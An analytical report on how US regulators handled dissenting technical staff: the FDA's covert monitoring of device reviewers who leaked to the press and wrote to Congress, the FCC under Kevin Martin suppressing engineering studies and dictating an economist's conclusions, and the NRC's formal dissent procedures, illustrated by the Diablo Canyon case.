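In January 2009 *The New York Times* quoted an internal memorandum about a device still under review. iCAD complained that FDA staff had given the reporter confidential documents about its product. That October a *Wall Street Journal* reporter read part of another internal review to Shuren's staff by telephone, and the centre checked who had opened the file. The HHS Office of Inspector General wrote that only one person had done so without a valid reason. It withheld his name, but the joint staff report identifies him as Robert Smith, a medical officer. The staff report also says officials passed four names from the search to the inspector general, so the check may have been less conclusive than the inspector general's account suggests.

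On 28 March 2010 the *Times* reported that managers wanted to approve GE's colonography application over repeated objections from scientists. It quoted Smith and drew on scores of internal documents. GE's lawyers wrote to the FDA on 16 April, complaining that the agency had illegally revealed the application and asking for an investigation. The letter reached the centre's executive officer, Ruth McKee, on 21 April. The next day a contractor secretly installed monitoring software on Smith's laptop.

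The contractors used two programs. Spector took a screenshot every few seconds and logged every keystroke, including passwords. At one screenshot every five seconds, it would produce 5,760 images in an eight-hour day. EnCase copied hard drives and any memory stick plugged into the computers, and could recover deleted files. McKee supplied the search terms, which were "colonography", the letter K followed by a string of numbers (the FDA's label for a 510(k) application), and the names of colleagues whose reports managers suspected Smith of ghostwriting. Spector could not apply these terms as it recorded, so it captured everything and a contractor then looked through the images for matches.

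The scientists sometimes used private email at work, so the images included Gmail and Yahoo messages. These included letters to congressional staff, conversations with lawyers, and draft complaints to the OSC with notes in the margins. The FDA also monitored the laptop of Smith, a licensed lawyer. According to the scientists' account in *Hardy v. Hamburg*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he was giving several colleagues legal advice on an OSC complaint.

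On 3 June the contractors sent managers an interim report that listed Smith and Paul Hardy, an engineer the centre had begun monitoring in May, as "primary" subjects. The "ancillary" group included Representative Chris Van Hollen and congressional aides, and one line mentioned members of Congress possibly "serving as conduits to the press". Nobody told the contractors to exclude correspondence with Congress. On 30 June the centre added three more scientists to the monitoring, which had ended by October 2011.

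No one later took responsibility for authorising the monitoring. Shuren testified that the FDA's chief information officer, Lori Davis, had authorised it and that he had not objected. Davis said she had treated McKee's request as the authorisation and knew of no written authorisation. The contractors' lead investigator said he had received no legal guidance.

Shuren gave one reason managers had handled the matter themselves. Early in 2010 the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, had barred the FDA's internal affairs office from investigating alleged crimes by employees who had complained about the agency, after Grassley raised concerns about such inquiries. Those cases had to go to the inspector general, who might decline them. But the centre started recording Smith's screen three weeks before the FDA asked the inspector general to investigate. He declined on 18 May because the referral lacked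 evidence of a crime and the disclosures raised whistleblower issues, but the monitoring continued.

In May 2012 a contractor preparing the surveillance records for the FDA put about 80,000 pages on a public website for six days. The disclosure was much larger than the leak that the surveillance was started to investigate. It included the scientists' messages to Congress and to their lawyers, as well as confidential FDA documents. The health department blamed the contractor, but the department had wrongly stated on its own order form that the files contained no sensitive or personal information.

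### Two accounts of the same surveillance

The inspector general and the Issa-Grassley staff published their findings within a day of each other in February 2014. Both found that the FDA had no policy on monitoring and had not taken legal advice before it began monitoring, but they disagreed or addressed different questions on most other points.

| Question | HHS Office of Inspector General | Issa-Grassley joint staff report |
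|---|---|---|
| Grounds for concern | Managers reasonably suspected leaks of confidential information | They had no legitimate purpose for a scheme that captured protected messages |
| Intent | No evidence that they set out to capture messages to Congress or the press | They "appeared to be engaged in a form of retaliation" |
| Lawfulness | Left to the courts | Unlawful where it captured messages to Congress and the OSC |
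| Results | The centre believed it had evidence of unauthorised disclosures | It never identified who had leaked to the newspapers |
| The FDA's new rules | Met the inspector general's recommendations | Did not protect whistleblowers from retaliation |

Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, called the staff report "highly partisan" and noted that it was not an official committee report. Democratic staff had attended the interviews but had little time to comment on the draft. The report also overstates how often the inspector general refused to act. The inspector general opened an investigation in July 2010, after the centre sent him evidence from the monitoring, and closed it that November when federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. His office also had a stake in the controversy, because its earlier inquiries into the device centre were part of it.

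The search terms support the inspector general's conclusion about intent. They concerned device applications and ghostwriting, and none named a member of Congress. Shuren added that the scientists had been complaining to Congress for 18 months before the monitoring began, so a manager who wanted to punish them for it could have acted sooner. But even if managers didn't plan to intercept letters to Congress, they might have chosen these five people for being persistent critics, and the monitoring would still have captured their messages to Congress. The inspector general did not settle whether managers chose them fairly. He was unable to interview Davis or the five scientists, whose lawyer didn't respond to his requests.

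The managers' choice of method looks harder to defend. They said they wanted to find the source of a past leak, yet they recorded future activity. The FDA's technical staff partly explained this by saying that messages sent through private webmail leave few traces on a computer. But one of the contractors testified that the FDA could have searched old messages on its own servers and that, to his knowledge, nobody had done so for Smith. That search would have been cheaper and less intrusive. Neither investigation found evidence that managers had considered any other method before they began monitoring.

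Shuren could not recall any proof that Smith had given confidential information to the press. The centre did conclude that staff had emailed confidential material to outsiders, including a former FDA scientist, though no court tested that conclusion. In spring 2011 the centre apologised to several companies. According to the joint staff report, the only disclosures that officials found on Hardy's computer were to Congress, and those were protected.

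### Trade secrets and protected disclosures

The FDA had a duty to investigate the leaks. Companies give it designs, test results and commercial plans that would be useful to competitors, and they might withhold information or stay out of the American market if they expected it to reach the press. An employee who reveals a trade secret may be committing a crime, and the agency can be sued. Shuren also argued that the leaks themselves made other scientists afraid to put opinions in writing that might appear in the press. If he was right, the leaks discouraged the open discussion that the reviewers said they wanted.

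The food and drug law makes it a crime to reveal companies' trade secrets, with an exemption for disclosures to Congress but not to the press. FDA regulations also cover "confidential commercial information", which can include the fact that a device is under review. Shuren acknowledged at the hearing that this fact was the confidential information at issue in the *Times* article on GE's product. Issa called the rule a "one-way gag order" because companies can announce their own applications whenever they like.

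The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and in 2010 it was unclear whether an agency regulation counted as "law". In January 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that it does not, in a case involving an air marshal named Robert MacLean. A reviewer who told a reporter today that a dangerous device was under review would therefore have a stronger defence than Smith did, as long as the disclosure did not also break a statute, such as the one on trade secrets. Shuren seems to have recognised part of this at the time, since a colleague told the inspector general's investigators that Shuren believed employees could give such information to the press if they thought the FDA was ignoring an urgent danger.

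A sensible leak inquiry would have separated these categories before it began, so that it could search for trade secrets sent to competitors or reporters and leave alone anything addressed to Congress, the OSC or a lawyer. This was practically impossible with Spector, because someone had to look at a message to find out whether it was protected.

The secrecy also made the scientific dispute harder to judge. A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish its reviews of newly approved drugs, but not of devices cleared through the 510(k) route, so outsiders had to rely on leaks to read the reviewers' objections to a scanner. Public bodies that test unreleased AI models under confidentiality agreements face a similar conflict.

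### What happened to the reviewers

Four of the five monitored scientists lost their posts. Managers put Smith on leave in July 2010 and let his appointment expire at the end of the month. They did not renew a second scientist's appointment that November. In December they gave a third scientist notice of removal for releasing agency information, although the FDA took her back temporarily from February 2012 to September 2013. The fourth, Hardy, was an officer in the Public Health Service, a uniformed corps, on assignment to the FDA. His managers gave him a negative performance review, and the corps then recommended against promoting him, which automatically ended his career in the corps in October 2011. The Center for Health Journalism's *Slap* (2011) reported that the OSC was fighting the decision. The fifth scientist still worked at the FDA in 2014.

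The managers' defence is strongest in Smith's case. Shuren described the branch as "toxic" and said that Smith's side held up reviews and intimidated colleagues who disagreed. Smith's managers had wanted to let his contract lapse in 2008, but the commissioner's office made them renew it. That suggests they might have let him go in 2010 even without a leak. But the reviewers had already begun to complain by 2008, so the first attempt could also have been retaliation. Smith's conduct is as hard to separate from his dissent as Carmen Segarra's was at the New York Fed.

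Six current and former staff, including Smith and Hardy, sued the FDA. Judge Reggie Walton dismissed the case in September 2014. He called their allegations "troubling" if true but did not decide whether they were. He ruled that Congress had set up a separate system for federal employees' complaints, and that five of the six had to complete the process at the OSC and the Merit Systems Protection Board before going to court.

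Walton reached that result by holding that targeted surveillance of whistleblowers was best understood as a "disciplinary or corrective action", which the Whistleblower Protection Act covers. The holding was useful to other employees, even though it kept the FDA reviewers from pursuing their claims in court. It may no longer hold after the 2020 appeals court ruling that an investigation is not in itself a personnel action, since an agency would probably describe monitoring as an investigation.

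The Board had already turned Hardy away because officers of the Public Health Service were not "employees" under the civil service law, and the law protecting military whistleblowers did not cover them either. Walton agreed that no whistleblower statute had protected Hardy when he joined the lawsuit. Congress extended whistleblower protection to these officers in July 2012, nine months after he lost his job.

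### Were the devices unsafe?

The reviewers' legal protection did not depend on their being right about the devices, so the joint staff report took no position on whether they were, although patients needed to know.

The OSC had separately referred to the health department a whistleblower's allegations about GE's colonography software and Carestream's digital mammography device. The Special Counsel, Carolyn Lerner, told President Obama that the agency's reports met the legal requirements and that its findings appeared reasonable. FDAnews' *Special Counsel Clears FDA of Wrongs In Device-Related Whistleblower Case* described this as a clearance, but her conclusion was narrower than that. The FDA had in effect investigated itself, and the OSC had no laboratory or clinical staff to repeat the work. The inspector general found that some documents were missing from the approval files but did not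 determine whether the FDA had approved the devices properly, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Later evidence on colonography mostly favours the managers. In 2013 two FDA advisory committees met jointly, and all 20 experts said the scan should remain an option for screening people without symptoms. Medicare began paying for it in 2025. This suggests that the product was not the danger the reviewers feared, but it does not settle whether the FDA had enough evidence in 2010 or whether the 510(k) route was right.

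The mammography software has a poorer record. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that after American clinics adopted computer-aided detection, false alarms rose from about 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies increased by about a fifth, with no clear gain in the number of cancers found. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues reported no improvement in accuracy when they compared about 500,000 mammograms read with such software to 130,000 read without it. Neither study tested the exact version of SecondLook that the FDA was reviewing in 2008, but both support the reviewers' general concern about needless biopsies.

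In 2020 the FDA placed this kind of software in its middle risk category, for which the normal route is 510(k), as the managers had preferred. It also required companies to show that the software improves radiologists' performance, which is close to the evidence the reviewers had wanted. Newer programs trained on large collections of images have since done better, including in a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. The reviewers were right to ask for clinical evidence, but wrong if they thought such software could never help.

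The effect of the surveillance itself on oversight is harder to determine, because no one has compared the centre's decisions before and after. The centre lost several experienced critics of its imaging reviews, and others had good reason to be careful about what they wrote. According to RAPS, Lerner warned in 2012 that monitoring emails to the OSC or Congress "could dissuade employees from making important disclosures". But Shuren believed that the leaks had silenced people too.

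### The rule on written authorisation

In June 2012 the White House budget office sent every federal agency a memorandum in which the OSC warned that monitoring designed to target disclosures to the OSC or inspectors general was "highly problematic". The memorandum did not mention disclosures to Congress. Later that year the FDA began requiring written approval from its chief counsel, or the counsel's delegate, before anyone could install Spector again.

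The FDA's interim policy of September 2013 went further, allowing only the commissioner, a deputy commissioner or the chief operating officer to authorise monitoring, and only in writing. A request had to state its reasons, factual basis and scope, and a committee and the agency's lawyers had to review it. The monitoring had to use the least invasive approach and could not target messages to Congress, the OSC or private lawyers. McKee, who had ordered the search terms in 2010, told the congressional committee that such a process would have helped.

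These rules would probably have delayed the monitoring of Smith, because someone would have had to explain in writing why a past leak required recording his future activity. They offered less protection once recording had begun. The policy barred managers from *targeting* protected messages, but a program that captures the whole screen will collect them anyway. Walter Harris, the chief operating officer, said his staff would stop and notify him if they came across one. Canterbury objected that this left Harris in control of the collected material, with no guaranteed legal review of how managers could use it. She wanted the FDA to refer suspected crimes to outside investigators, who would have no stake in whether a reviewer had embarrassed the agency.

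## Engineers and economists at the Federal Communications Commission, 2003 to 2008

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American broadcasters, telephone companies and cable companies, and sets the rules for most civilian use of the radio spectrum. Five commissioners vote on its rules, but the chairman directs the engineers, economists and lawyers who prepare them. The law bars more than two commissioners from discussing FCC business together outside a public meeting (Government Accountability Office, *FCC Management*, 2009). Each commissioner therefore relies heavily on staff analysis, and a chairman who controls that analysis has far more influence than a single vote provides.

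Kevin Martin, a Republican, became FCC chairman in March 2005. His critics accused him of reorganising the whole agency to move people who disagreed with him into jobs where they had no influence. The alleged conduct was broader than that of FDA managers, who monitored five individual critics.

### The House investigation

In January 2008 the senior Democrats and Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee jointly opened an inquiry into Martin's management, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The resulting report, *Deception and Distrust: The Federal Communications Commission under Chairman Kevin J. Martin*, came out that December as the work of the Democratic majority's staff alone.

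ARRL's *Congressional Committee Members Release Report Lambasting FCC Chairman Kevin Martin* (2008) reports that the investigators interviewed 73 people from the FCC and the industry, went through 95 boxes of paper documents and set up a secure email address for employees. The investigators described 12 allegations and said they had not substantiated all of them. ARRL, the national association of amateur radio operators, had just won a court case against the FCC, so it was not a neutral source, but it quoted the investigators' report at length.

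The House Energy and Commerce Committee would normally have held hearings, but it published a report instead because key witnesses "were unwilling to testify or even have their names become known". The committee had told FCC employees at the outset that the law protected them from retaliation, but this evidently did not persuade them. Their fear is evidence of a chilling effect, but it also means that nobody cross-examined them in public. Martin and two of his senior officials ignored the committee's invitation to meet, where they could have answered the allegations.

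The report said that nearly every senior position changed hands after Martin took over. New chairmen usually bring in some of their own people, but this reorganisation also reached staff with no management role, who "found themselves inexplicably reassigned". Experienced senior employees ended up in junior posts, and the investigators thought that some important proceedings had been delayed as a result. According to the trade newsletter RBR, staff described a colleague whom the chairman had moved for disagreeing with him as having been "Martinized". Cablefax's *Turning Up the Heat* relayed a report that an official named Johnson, who had worked on media issues since the 1960s, retired after hearing that he would be moved to homeland security work.

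A reorganisation is an effective way to sideline someone because it is hard to challenge. As in the Ortiz example, the agency can point to everyone else it moved, and if a chairman moves almost everyone, each dissenter's transfer looks like part of the reorganisation. The allegation is also hard to prove, because so many moves must have included many people who had never disagreed with Martin, and nobody can tell from the number of moves alone which ones were punishment.

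Martin's spokesman replied that the committee had not found "any violations of rules, laws or procedures" after a year's work. He said that Martin had followed the same procedures as chairmen of both parties for 20 years, and that more than 600 employees had spent 11,620 hours answering the committee's requests. TV Technology's *House Report Blasts Martin* noted that the reply did not directly address any of the allegations.

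Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, supported the inquiry at first but would not endorse the result. His aide Larry Neal said the investigation had established that Martin "doesn't play well with others", according to Next TV's *Democratic Report Slams FCC's Martin*. Some people with no reason to protect Martin were also unimpressed. A former senior Democratic aide told the Los Angeles Times (*Panel faults leadership at FCC*) that, "bad manners" aside, the report lacked clear evidence of wrongdoing. Communications lawyers writing on CommLawBlog also saw no punishable violation, though they found the internal emails attached to the report damning.

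### Radio signals from power lines

One of the 12 allegations concerned broadband over power lines, which delivers internet access through the electricity network. Equipment on the poles sends data along the wires as radio-frequency signals between 1.7 and 80 megahertz. Overhead power lines have no shielding, so some of the signal escapes as radio waves. Amateur operators, ships, aircraft, emergency services and radio astronomers use frequencies in that range.

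In October 2004, under Martin's predecessor Michael Powell, the FCC allowed the technology to operate without licences. The agency hoped to create a competitor to cable and telephone broadband, and judged the risk of harmful interference to be low. Operators had to be able to turn down, or "notch", any frequency on which they caused interference.

The power-line companies said the leaks came only from particular devices on certain poles. The amateurs said the whole length of the wire radiated, which would make a wired city an antenna several miles across.

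The FCC and ARRL also disagreed about how quickly the signal faded with distance. For frequencies below 30 megahertz, the FCC sets its emission limit at 30 metres from the source. Measuring from that far away is awkward, so testers may measure from closer and convert the reading. The FCC assumed that a signal loses 40 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance, so its power falls by a factor of 10,000. ARRL argued for 20 decibels, a factor of 100. CommLawBlog's *Court to FCC Not Bad But Try Again* (2008), by a lawyer for the power-line side, sets out the arithmetic.

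When a tester measures 3 metres from the line, a system passes under the FCC's assumption if its power there is up to 10,000 times the 30-metre limit. If the signal fades at ARRL's rate, it will be only 100 times weaker at 30 metres, and a system that just passed will exceed the limit there by a factor of 100. The error shrinks as the tester moves back, to a factor of nine at 10 metres. A notch of 20 decibels, which cuts power by 99 per cent, would only bring the system that just passed at 3 metres back down to the ordinary limit.

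Engineers in the FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology took field measurements and produced five studies, two on particular companies' equipment and three on trial areas in New York, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The commission cited its field tests in support of the rule, but released the studies only afterwards, in December 2004, with passages blacked out. It said these passages contained "preliminary or partial results or staff opinions" on which it had not relied.

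### ARRL v. FCC

ARRL sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided *Amer Radio Relay v. FCC, et al* on 25 April 2008. Judge Judith Rogers explained that an agency making a rule must let the public comment on the technical studies behind it. The commission could believe some parts of its engineers' work and not others, but it could not rely on a study while hiding the parts where the engineers explained their method or urged caution. The judges had read the full versions privately. In the public version, one blacked-out page still carried the heading "New Information Arguing for Caution".

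Courts normally defer to an agency's engineers, but the court found that the FCC had not properly justified its 40-decibel figure for the rate of decay. A study by another federal agency had cast doubt on the figure. ARRL had also submitted three British studies that pointed towards 20 decibels, and the commission had dismissed them in one sentence. The court told the commission to publish the staff studies, take comments, and either justify its figure or choose another.

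ARRL lost its larger arguments. The court held that the FCC could allow unlicensed use of the technology and had adequately explained why it would not limit that use to frequencies that amateurs do not use. The rule stayed in force in the meantime.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, accepted that precedent required disclosure but thought the precedent was wrong. The Administrative Procedure Act requires notice, a chance to comment and a short statement of reasons, and he found nothing in its text about releasing staff studies. He would also have upheld the 40-decibel figure, since the evidence conflicted and the commission had promised to look again if better data appeared. His argument for the figure is reasonable up to a point, because an agency has to pick a number before the evidence is complete. But it is difficult to say how complete the evidence was while part of it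 remained hidden.

The commission released the full studies a year later, after ARRL filed a new request under the Obama administration's more open records policy. ARRL (2009) then compared the versions. In a note on the test in Allentown, Pennsylvania, which the FCC had deleted, the engineers had written that the line was "NOT A POINT SOURCE" and that emissions showed no noticeable decay 230 metres along it. This supported the amateurs' claim that the wire itself radiated, but it did not settle the argument over 40 or 20 decibels, which was about how the signal fades as a listener moves away from the line.

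Another deletion is harder to excuse, because the FCC blacked out its engineers' answer to a company's argument but left the argument itself in the public version. The engineers had found that the company's system exceeded the limits. Its chief technical officer argued that the system would have passed if they had measured the distance from a different part of the pole, and the staff called this argument "invalid".

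Martin said that Powell was responsible for the withheld data. Powell was responsible for the original rule, but the FCC reaffirmed it in August 2006, when Martin was chairman, and its lawyers continued to defend the deletions in court. Martin's spokesman also claimed that the committee had found no violation of law, but according to ARRL, the committee's report cited the court's finding that the FCC had violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

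The FCC sidelined its engineers by hiding their conclusions, but none of these accounts alleges that it punished them. The court could undo the concealment only because the commission had publicly relied on the studies. Judge David Tatel pointed out in a separate opinion that an agency can keep a staff study out of the record altogether "simply by declining to rely on" it.

The full studies came out four and a half years after the rule, and by then power-line broadband had largely failed in the market. ARRL had won the right to see and answer the engineers' evidence, but it did not get the number it wanted. In 2011 the commission kept 40 decibels as its standard figure for the rate of decay, though it let operators measure the real rate at a site instead and required a deeper notch.

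### The cable report with a conclusion chosen in advance

American cable companies sold most channels in large bundles. In 2004 congressional leaders asked the FCC whether customers would be better off buying channels singly, or "à la carte". That November the FCC's Media Bureau reported that most households would probably pay more if they did. Kevin Martin, who became the FCC's chairman in 2005, favoured à la carte pricing, and in February 2006 he released a second report, which found that many households could pay less.

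| | November 2004 report | February 2006 report |
|---|---|---|
| Cable networks a household could buy before its bill rose | Fewer than 9 | As many as 14 |
| Change in the bill for a household buying 11, the average number watched | 14 to 30 per cent higher | Between 13 per cent lower and 4 per cent higher |
| Households covered | Cable and satellite households generally | Those with digital service, which was 40 per cent of cable households and all satellite households |

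Part of the difference may come from the last row, because households with digital service did not need to pay for a new set-top box.

The committee obtained emails from the period between the two reports in which Martin's senior legal adviser, Catherine Bohigian, gave instructions to Daniel Shiman, a career economist. *Deception and Distrust* (Office of Speaker Nancy Pelosi, 2008) identifies Shiman as the lead writer. On 8 July 2005, Bohigian told him that the conclusion was "supposed to be that a la carte could be cheaper for the consumers". Shiman resisted. Two minutes later, she wrote that the report could not conclude that most bills would probably rise, and added: "If that is going to be the conclusion, we need to stop now."

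She was threatening to end the project, not Shiman's career. But according to the House report, Martin had already taken the job away from other staff after they failed to produce the reversal he wanted within ten days, and had demoted the long-time leader of the Media Bureau, who eventually left the commission. Shiman had good reason to think he might suffer for refusing. Of the demotions in the report, this one is the most clearly linked to a particular disagreement, although the link rests on the investigators' account of Martin's motive.

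Martin had serious grounds for objecting to the first report. It was based on a model that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had built for the cable industry's trade association, and he told the Senate in November 2005 that the report contained analytical and mathematical errors, according to Multichannel News' *FCC Study Supports Case for A La Carte*. A new chairman who distrusts a study paid for by the industry he regulates should order another one.

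However, the second report used the same model with different assumptions. Goldfarb (2006), in *The FCC's "a la Carte" Reports*, compared the two for Congress's research service. The model assumed that networks and cable companies would raise prices enough to maintain their cash flow, which ruled out the possibility that choice would lower prices. Goldfarb also thought that the first report might have exaggerated the loss of advertising. But the second report was wrong to say that the first assumed people would watch nearly 25 per cent less television. The 23 per cent fall in the model applied only to channels funded by advertising, and viewers would make up part of it elsewhere. Goldfarb concluded that most of the second report's criticisms were either unsupported by market data or impossible to prove, and that neither report was definitive.

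The question was uncertain enough that an honest economist could have answered it either way. That makes the emails worse, because readers could not check the answer against hard data and were relying on the FCC's economists to have reached it themselves. Michael Silva, at the New York Fed, asked Carmen Segarra to soften a finding she had already made, whereas Bohigian told Shiman what his finding would be while Shiman was still writing.

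Neither report was a rule or had the full commission's approval, so there was no decision to challenge and no court could intervene as one did over power lines. An outside economist like Goldfarb could see that the reports conflicted and criticize their assumptions, but only the committee, which could demand documents, could show that Martin's office had dictated the result.

A vote by the other commissioners offered some protection. In November 2007 Martin tried to adopt a report finding that cable had passed the threshold of 70 per cent availability and 70 per cent take-up, which would have given the FCC more power over the industry. His staff's analysis omitted data used in earlier reports and featured the only source that put cable above the threshold. Robert McDowell, a fellow Republican on the commission, wrote in an email that "the books have been cooked". The commissioners voted to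 revise the report, but RBR noted that it was still unpublished a year later.

### The media ownership drafts

In September 2006, at a Senate hearing on Martin's renomination, Senator Barbara Boxer presented an unpublished FCC study from 2004. In it, two of the commission's economists, Keith Brown and Peter Alexander, found that locally owned television stations carried more local news, according to KPBS's *FCC Study of TV Ownership Comes to Light* (2006). Democracy Now!'s *FCC Ordered Destruction of Report Critical of Media Concentration* reported that local ownership added almost five minutes of news to a broadcast. The finding was awkward for the FCC, which had voted in 2003 to let companies own more stations. A second unpublished draft found that the number of radio stations rose by 5.9 per cent between 1996 and 2003, while the number of owners fell by 35 per cent.

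Adam Candeub, a former lawyer in the Media Bureau, said that senior managers had ordered an end to the television study and "wanted all the copies collected". The Los Angeles Times noted in *FCC Lawyer Says TV Study Was Hushed* that Candeub had not worked on the study himself. Martin said that he had never seen either draft and asked the FCC's inspector general to investigate.

The inspector general's office spent a year on what it called the largest investigation in its history. In October 2007 it concluded that the evidence did not substantiate the claims that managers had suppressed the drafts or ordered one of them destroyed. It said that disputes over quality and timing had kept the television study from publication, and that managers' "like or dislike of the results was not a factor". But it raised questions about the reasons for withholding the radio draft.

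Candeub did not trust the process and refused to be questioned, and the investigators had no power to compel him. His refusal weakened his case, since he was best placed to say where the order had come from. But Michael Copps, a Democratic commissioner, complained that the inquiry had not interviewed key staff or sought to question officials all the way up the chain of command. He also said it had not explained why the study went unfinished when supervising economists thought its technical flaws were easy to fix. The Benton Institute's *FCC: No Suppression of Ownership Report* collected these objections.

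The House report later said that the inspector general, Kent Nilsson, whom Martin had appointed, was personally close to Martin and many of his staff. That is a reasonable concern about the office, but less so about this inquiry, because the drafts dated from Powell's time. Someone had stopped the television study, but the inspector general did not show that the reason was political. If anyone ordered the study destroyed, the order failed, because a copy reached Boxer and the FCC later posted both drafts on its website.

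The drafts also support Tatel's point about studies an agency leaves out of its record. The FCC had not cited the television study in support of any rule, so a company or campaign group suing over media ownership would have had no reason to know it existed. The study came to light only because someone leaked it to Congress.

### The commission's staff since 2008

Martin left in January 2009. In December 2009 the GAO, a more neutral body, confirmed part of the House report. The FCC had no written policy on commissioners' access to staff analyses, and some chairmen had restricted that access. Coordination between bureaus was so informal that final analyses did not always include input from all the relevant staff. People outside the agency worried about the chairman's influence over its engineering and economic offices. A large share of the engineers and economists would be eligible to retire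 by 2011, and the agency was struggling to recruit good replacements. The GAO recommended written rules on access and targets for technical expertise, and the FCC generally agreed.

In emails from March 2025, Erin Boone signs as both senior counsel to FCC Chairman Brendan Carr and acting chief of the Media Bureau. The FCC (2026) released the emails in a lawsuit brought by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. An economist in the bureau who disagreed with the chairman's office would have had to raise the disagreement with a member of that office. The arrangement is not evidence that anyone retaliated against staff.

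The Media Bureau later approved the broadcaster Nexstar's purchase of its rival TEGNA without a vote of the commissioners. According to the Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC*, the bureau refused to attach a dissent by Commissioner Anna Gomez, who wanted her objections in the record for any court that reviewed the deal. Staff engineers rarely have the option Gomez had of objecting in public.

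The firmest recent finding of retaliation in a federal communications body concerns FirstNet, which is part of the Commerce Department rather than the FCC and oversees a national wireless network for emergency services. In August 2025 the department's inspector general announced that senior FirstNet officials had punished an employee for giving information to his office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FirstNet Authority Obstructed Audits, Punished Whistleblower, Says Inspector General* (2025). The office also found that senior officials had worked to obstruct its audits. Its report, *Investigation into Allegations That FirstNet Authority Senior Officials Interfered with OIG Audits* (2025), summarises the complaints, which included an alleged plan to look for compromising information about the inspector general. FirstNet's leadership changed after the reports.

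## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures for staff dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants, has had written rules since 1980 for staff who disagree with its decisions. The Federal Communications Commission, by contrast, handled staff analysis largely by informal practice. Auditors, review panels and survey companies have repeatedly studied the NRC's rules, and their studies provide unusually good evidence of how a formal dissent channel works in a technical regulator.

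Up to five commissioners lead the NRC, and an executive director for operations manages most of the staff. An engineer who objects to a document still under review can file a non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, the engineer can file a differing professional opinion instead.

### How the procedures work

The NRC set out its rules for non-concurrence in one management directive (NRC, 2014) and its rules for differing professional opinions in another (NRC, 2015). It shortened the timetable for both procedures in March 2026.

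| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees who wrote, reviewed or contributed to the draft | Employees and contractors |
| Who examines it | A coordinator, with no panel | A panel of at least three people |
| Who decides | Usually the senior manager about to sign the document | The office director or regional administrator responsible |
| Time allowed before 2026 | No fixed limit | A goal of 120 calendar days |
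| Appeal | None, but the employee can later file a differing professional opinion | Employees only, within 21 days, with a goal of 80 days for an answer |
| Publication | If the employee asks and managers agree | If the objector asks and managers agree |

Both procedures exclude staff in confidential or policy-making appointments, which leaves open how the NRC would treat anyone it moved into Schedule Policy/Career.

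An employee who wants to non-concur must first try to settle the matter informally. When the draft circulates for formal approval, the employee writes "Non-Concur" on its approval page and fills in a form with reasons and alternatives, ideally within a week. The employee's supervisor can add comments. A coordinator then agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee, consults the other reviewers and, if the employee wants a written answer, drafts one. The manager normally can't sign the document until this process is finished. If the document goes to the commissioners, the form must go with it.

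A differing professional opinion begins with a written statement of what the agency has decided, why the objector thinks it is wrong and what could happen if nothing changes. Someone who fears exposure can ask a manager to submit the statement, but the programme does not accept fully anonymous filings. The objector can nominate three people for the panel that reviews it, and the panel should include one of them. The chair is a senior executive, normally from another office, and can't be the objector's first- or second-line supervisor. As far as possible, panel members should have had no part in the disputed decision. They must ignore the objector's qualifications and possible motives.

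The panel only gives advice, and the person who receives it often runs the office whose position is in dispute. An employee can appeal to the executive director, or to the commission if their office reports to it, but neither has to convene a new panel. The employee must carry out the final decision even if they still think it is wrong.

Managers also make the final decision on publication, subject to freedom of information law. But the NRC (2014) described itself in a blog post as unique among agencies with similar processes because it publishes summaries of its decisions on differing professional opinions and releases key records if the objector asks.

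### An inspector's objection at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck spent about five years as the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2008 seismologists identified a new fault less than a kilometre offshore. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, later calculated that this fault and two others nearby could shake the plant with peak accelerations of about 0.6 to 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity.

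The plant's licence required that the reactors be able to shut down safely after shaking of 0.4 g. The company had also analysed the plant for shaking of 0.75 g from an earthquake on a larger fault, but with less cautious engineering assumptions. Peck argued that the new figures exceeded the 0.4 g limit, so the plant should not run until the company had met the stricter test or obtained a change to its licence. His managers replied that the new figures were still below 0.75 g, which the plant had already been shown to withstand.

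In early 2012, Peck refused to concur with an inspection report on the subject, but the agency issued it anyway. He filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. A panel reviewed it, and the office director rejected it in May 2014. Peck appealed, and the executive director, Mark Satorius, rejected the appeal that September. The agency then released the case file. The Associated Press had already reported on Peck's objection by then.

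The process took about 14 months, and Peck lost at every stage. But he received a written answer from the agency's most senior manager, and outsiders could read both sides. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC required every plant to reassess its earthquake risk, and in 2019 it accepted Diablo Canyon's reassessment without ordering changes. That supports the managers on safety but does not settle Peck's narrower question of whether the plant had been complying with its licence.

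It is also disputed whether he suffered for objecting. He moved to a teaching job at the NRC's training centre in Tennessee. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, alleges in *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* that the agency responded to a Diablo Canyon inspector's non-concurrences with "harassment, intimidation, and investigation". It also alleges that repeated investigations found no wrongdoing but damaged his career. These allegations are not official findings.

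### What objectors told the auditors

A dissent channel can fail because staff don't use it, because they suffer for using it, or because their objections change nothing. Most research on the NRC is about whether staff suffer for dissenting.

The agency assessed its procedures in 1987, 1989 and 1994. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), all three assessments found that staff still feared reprisals. The 1994 panel surveyed all employees. Of those who replied, 25 per cent thought the climate for filing was favourable, 40 per cent did not, and 33 per cent had no opinion. Some called filing "suicidal to your career". These figures come from a later internal study of reprisal, which the agency released with redactions in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

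The 1994 panel also found signs that employees who had used the process were more satisfied with it than those who had not. Using the process may therefore have gone better than employees feared, although those who feared it most would have been less likely to file.

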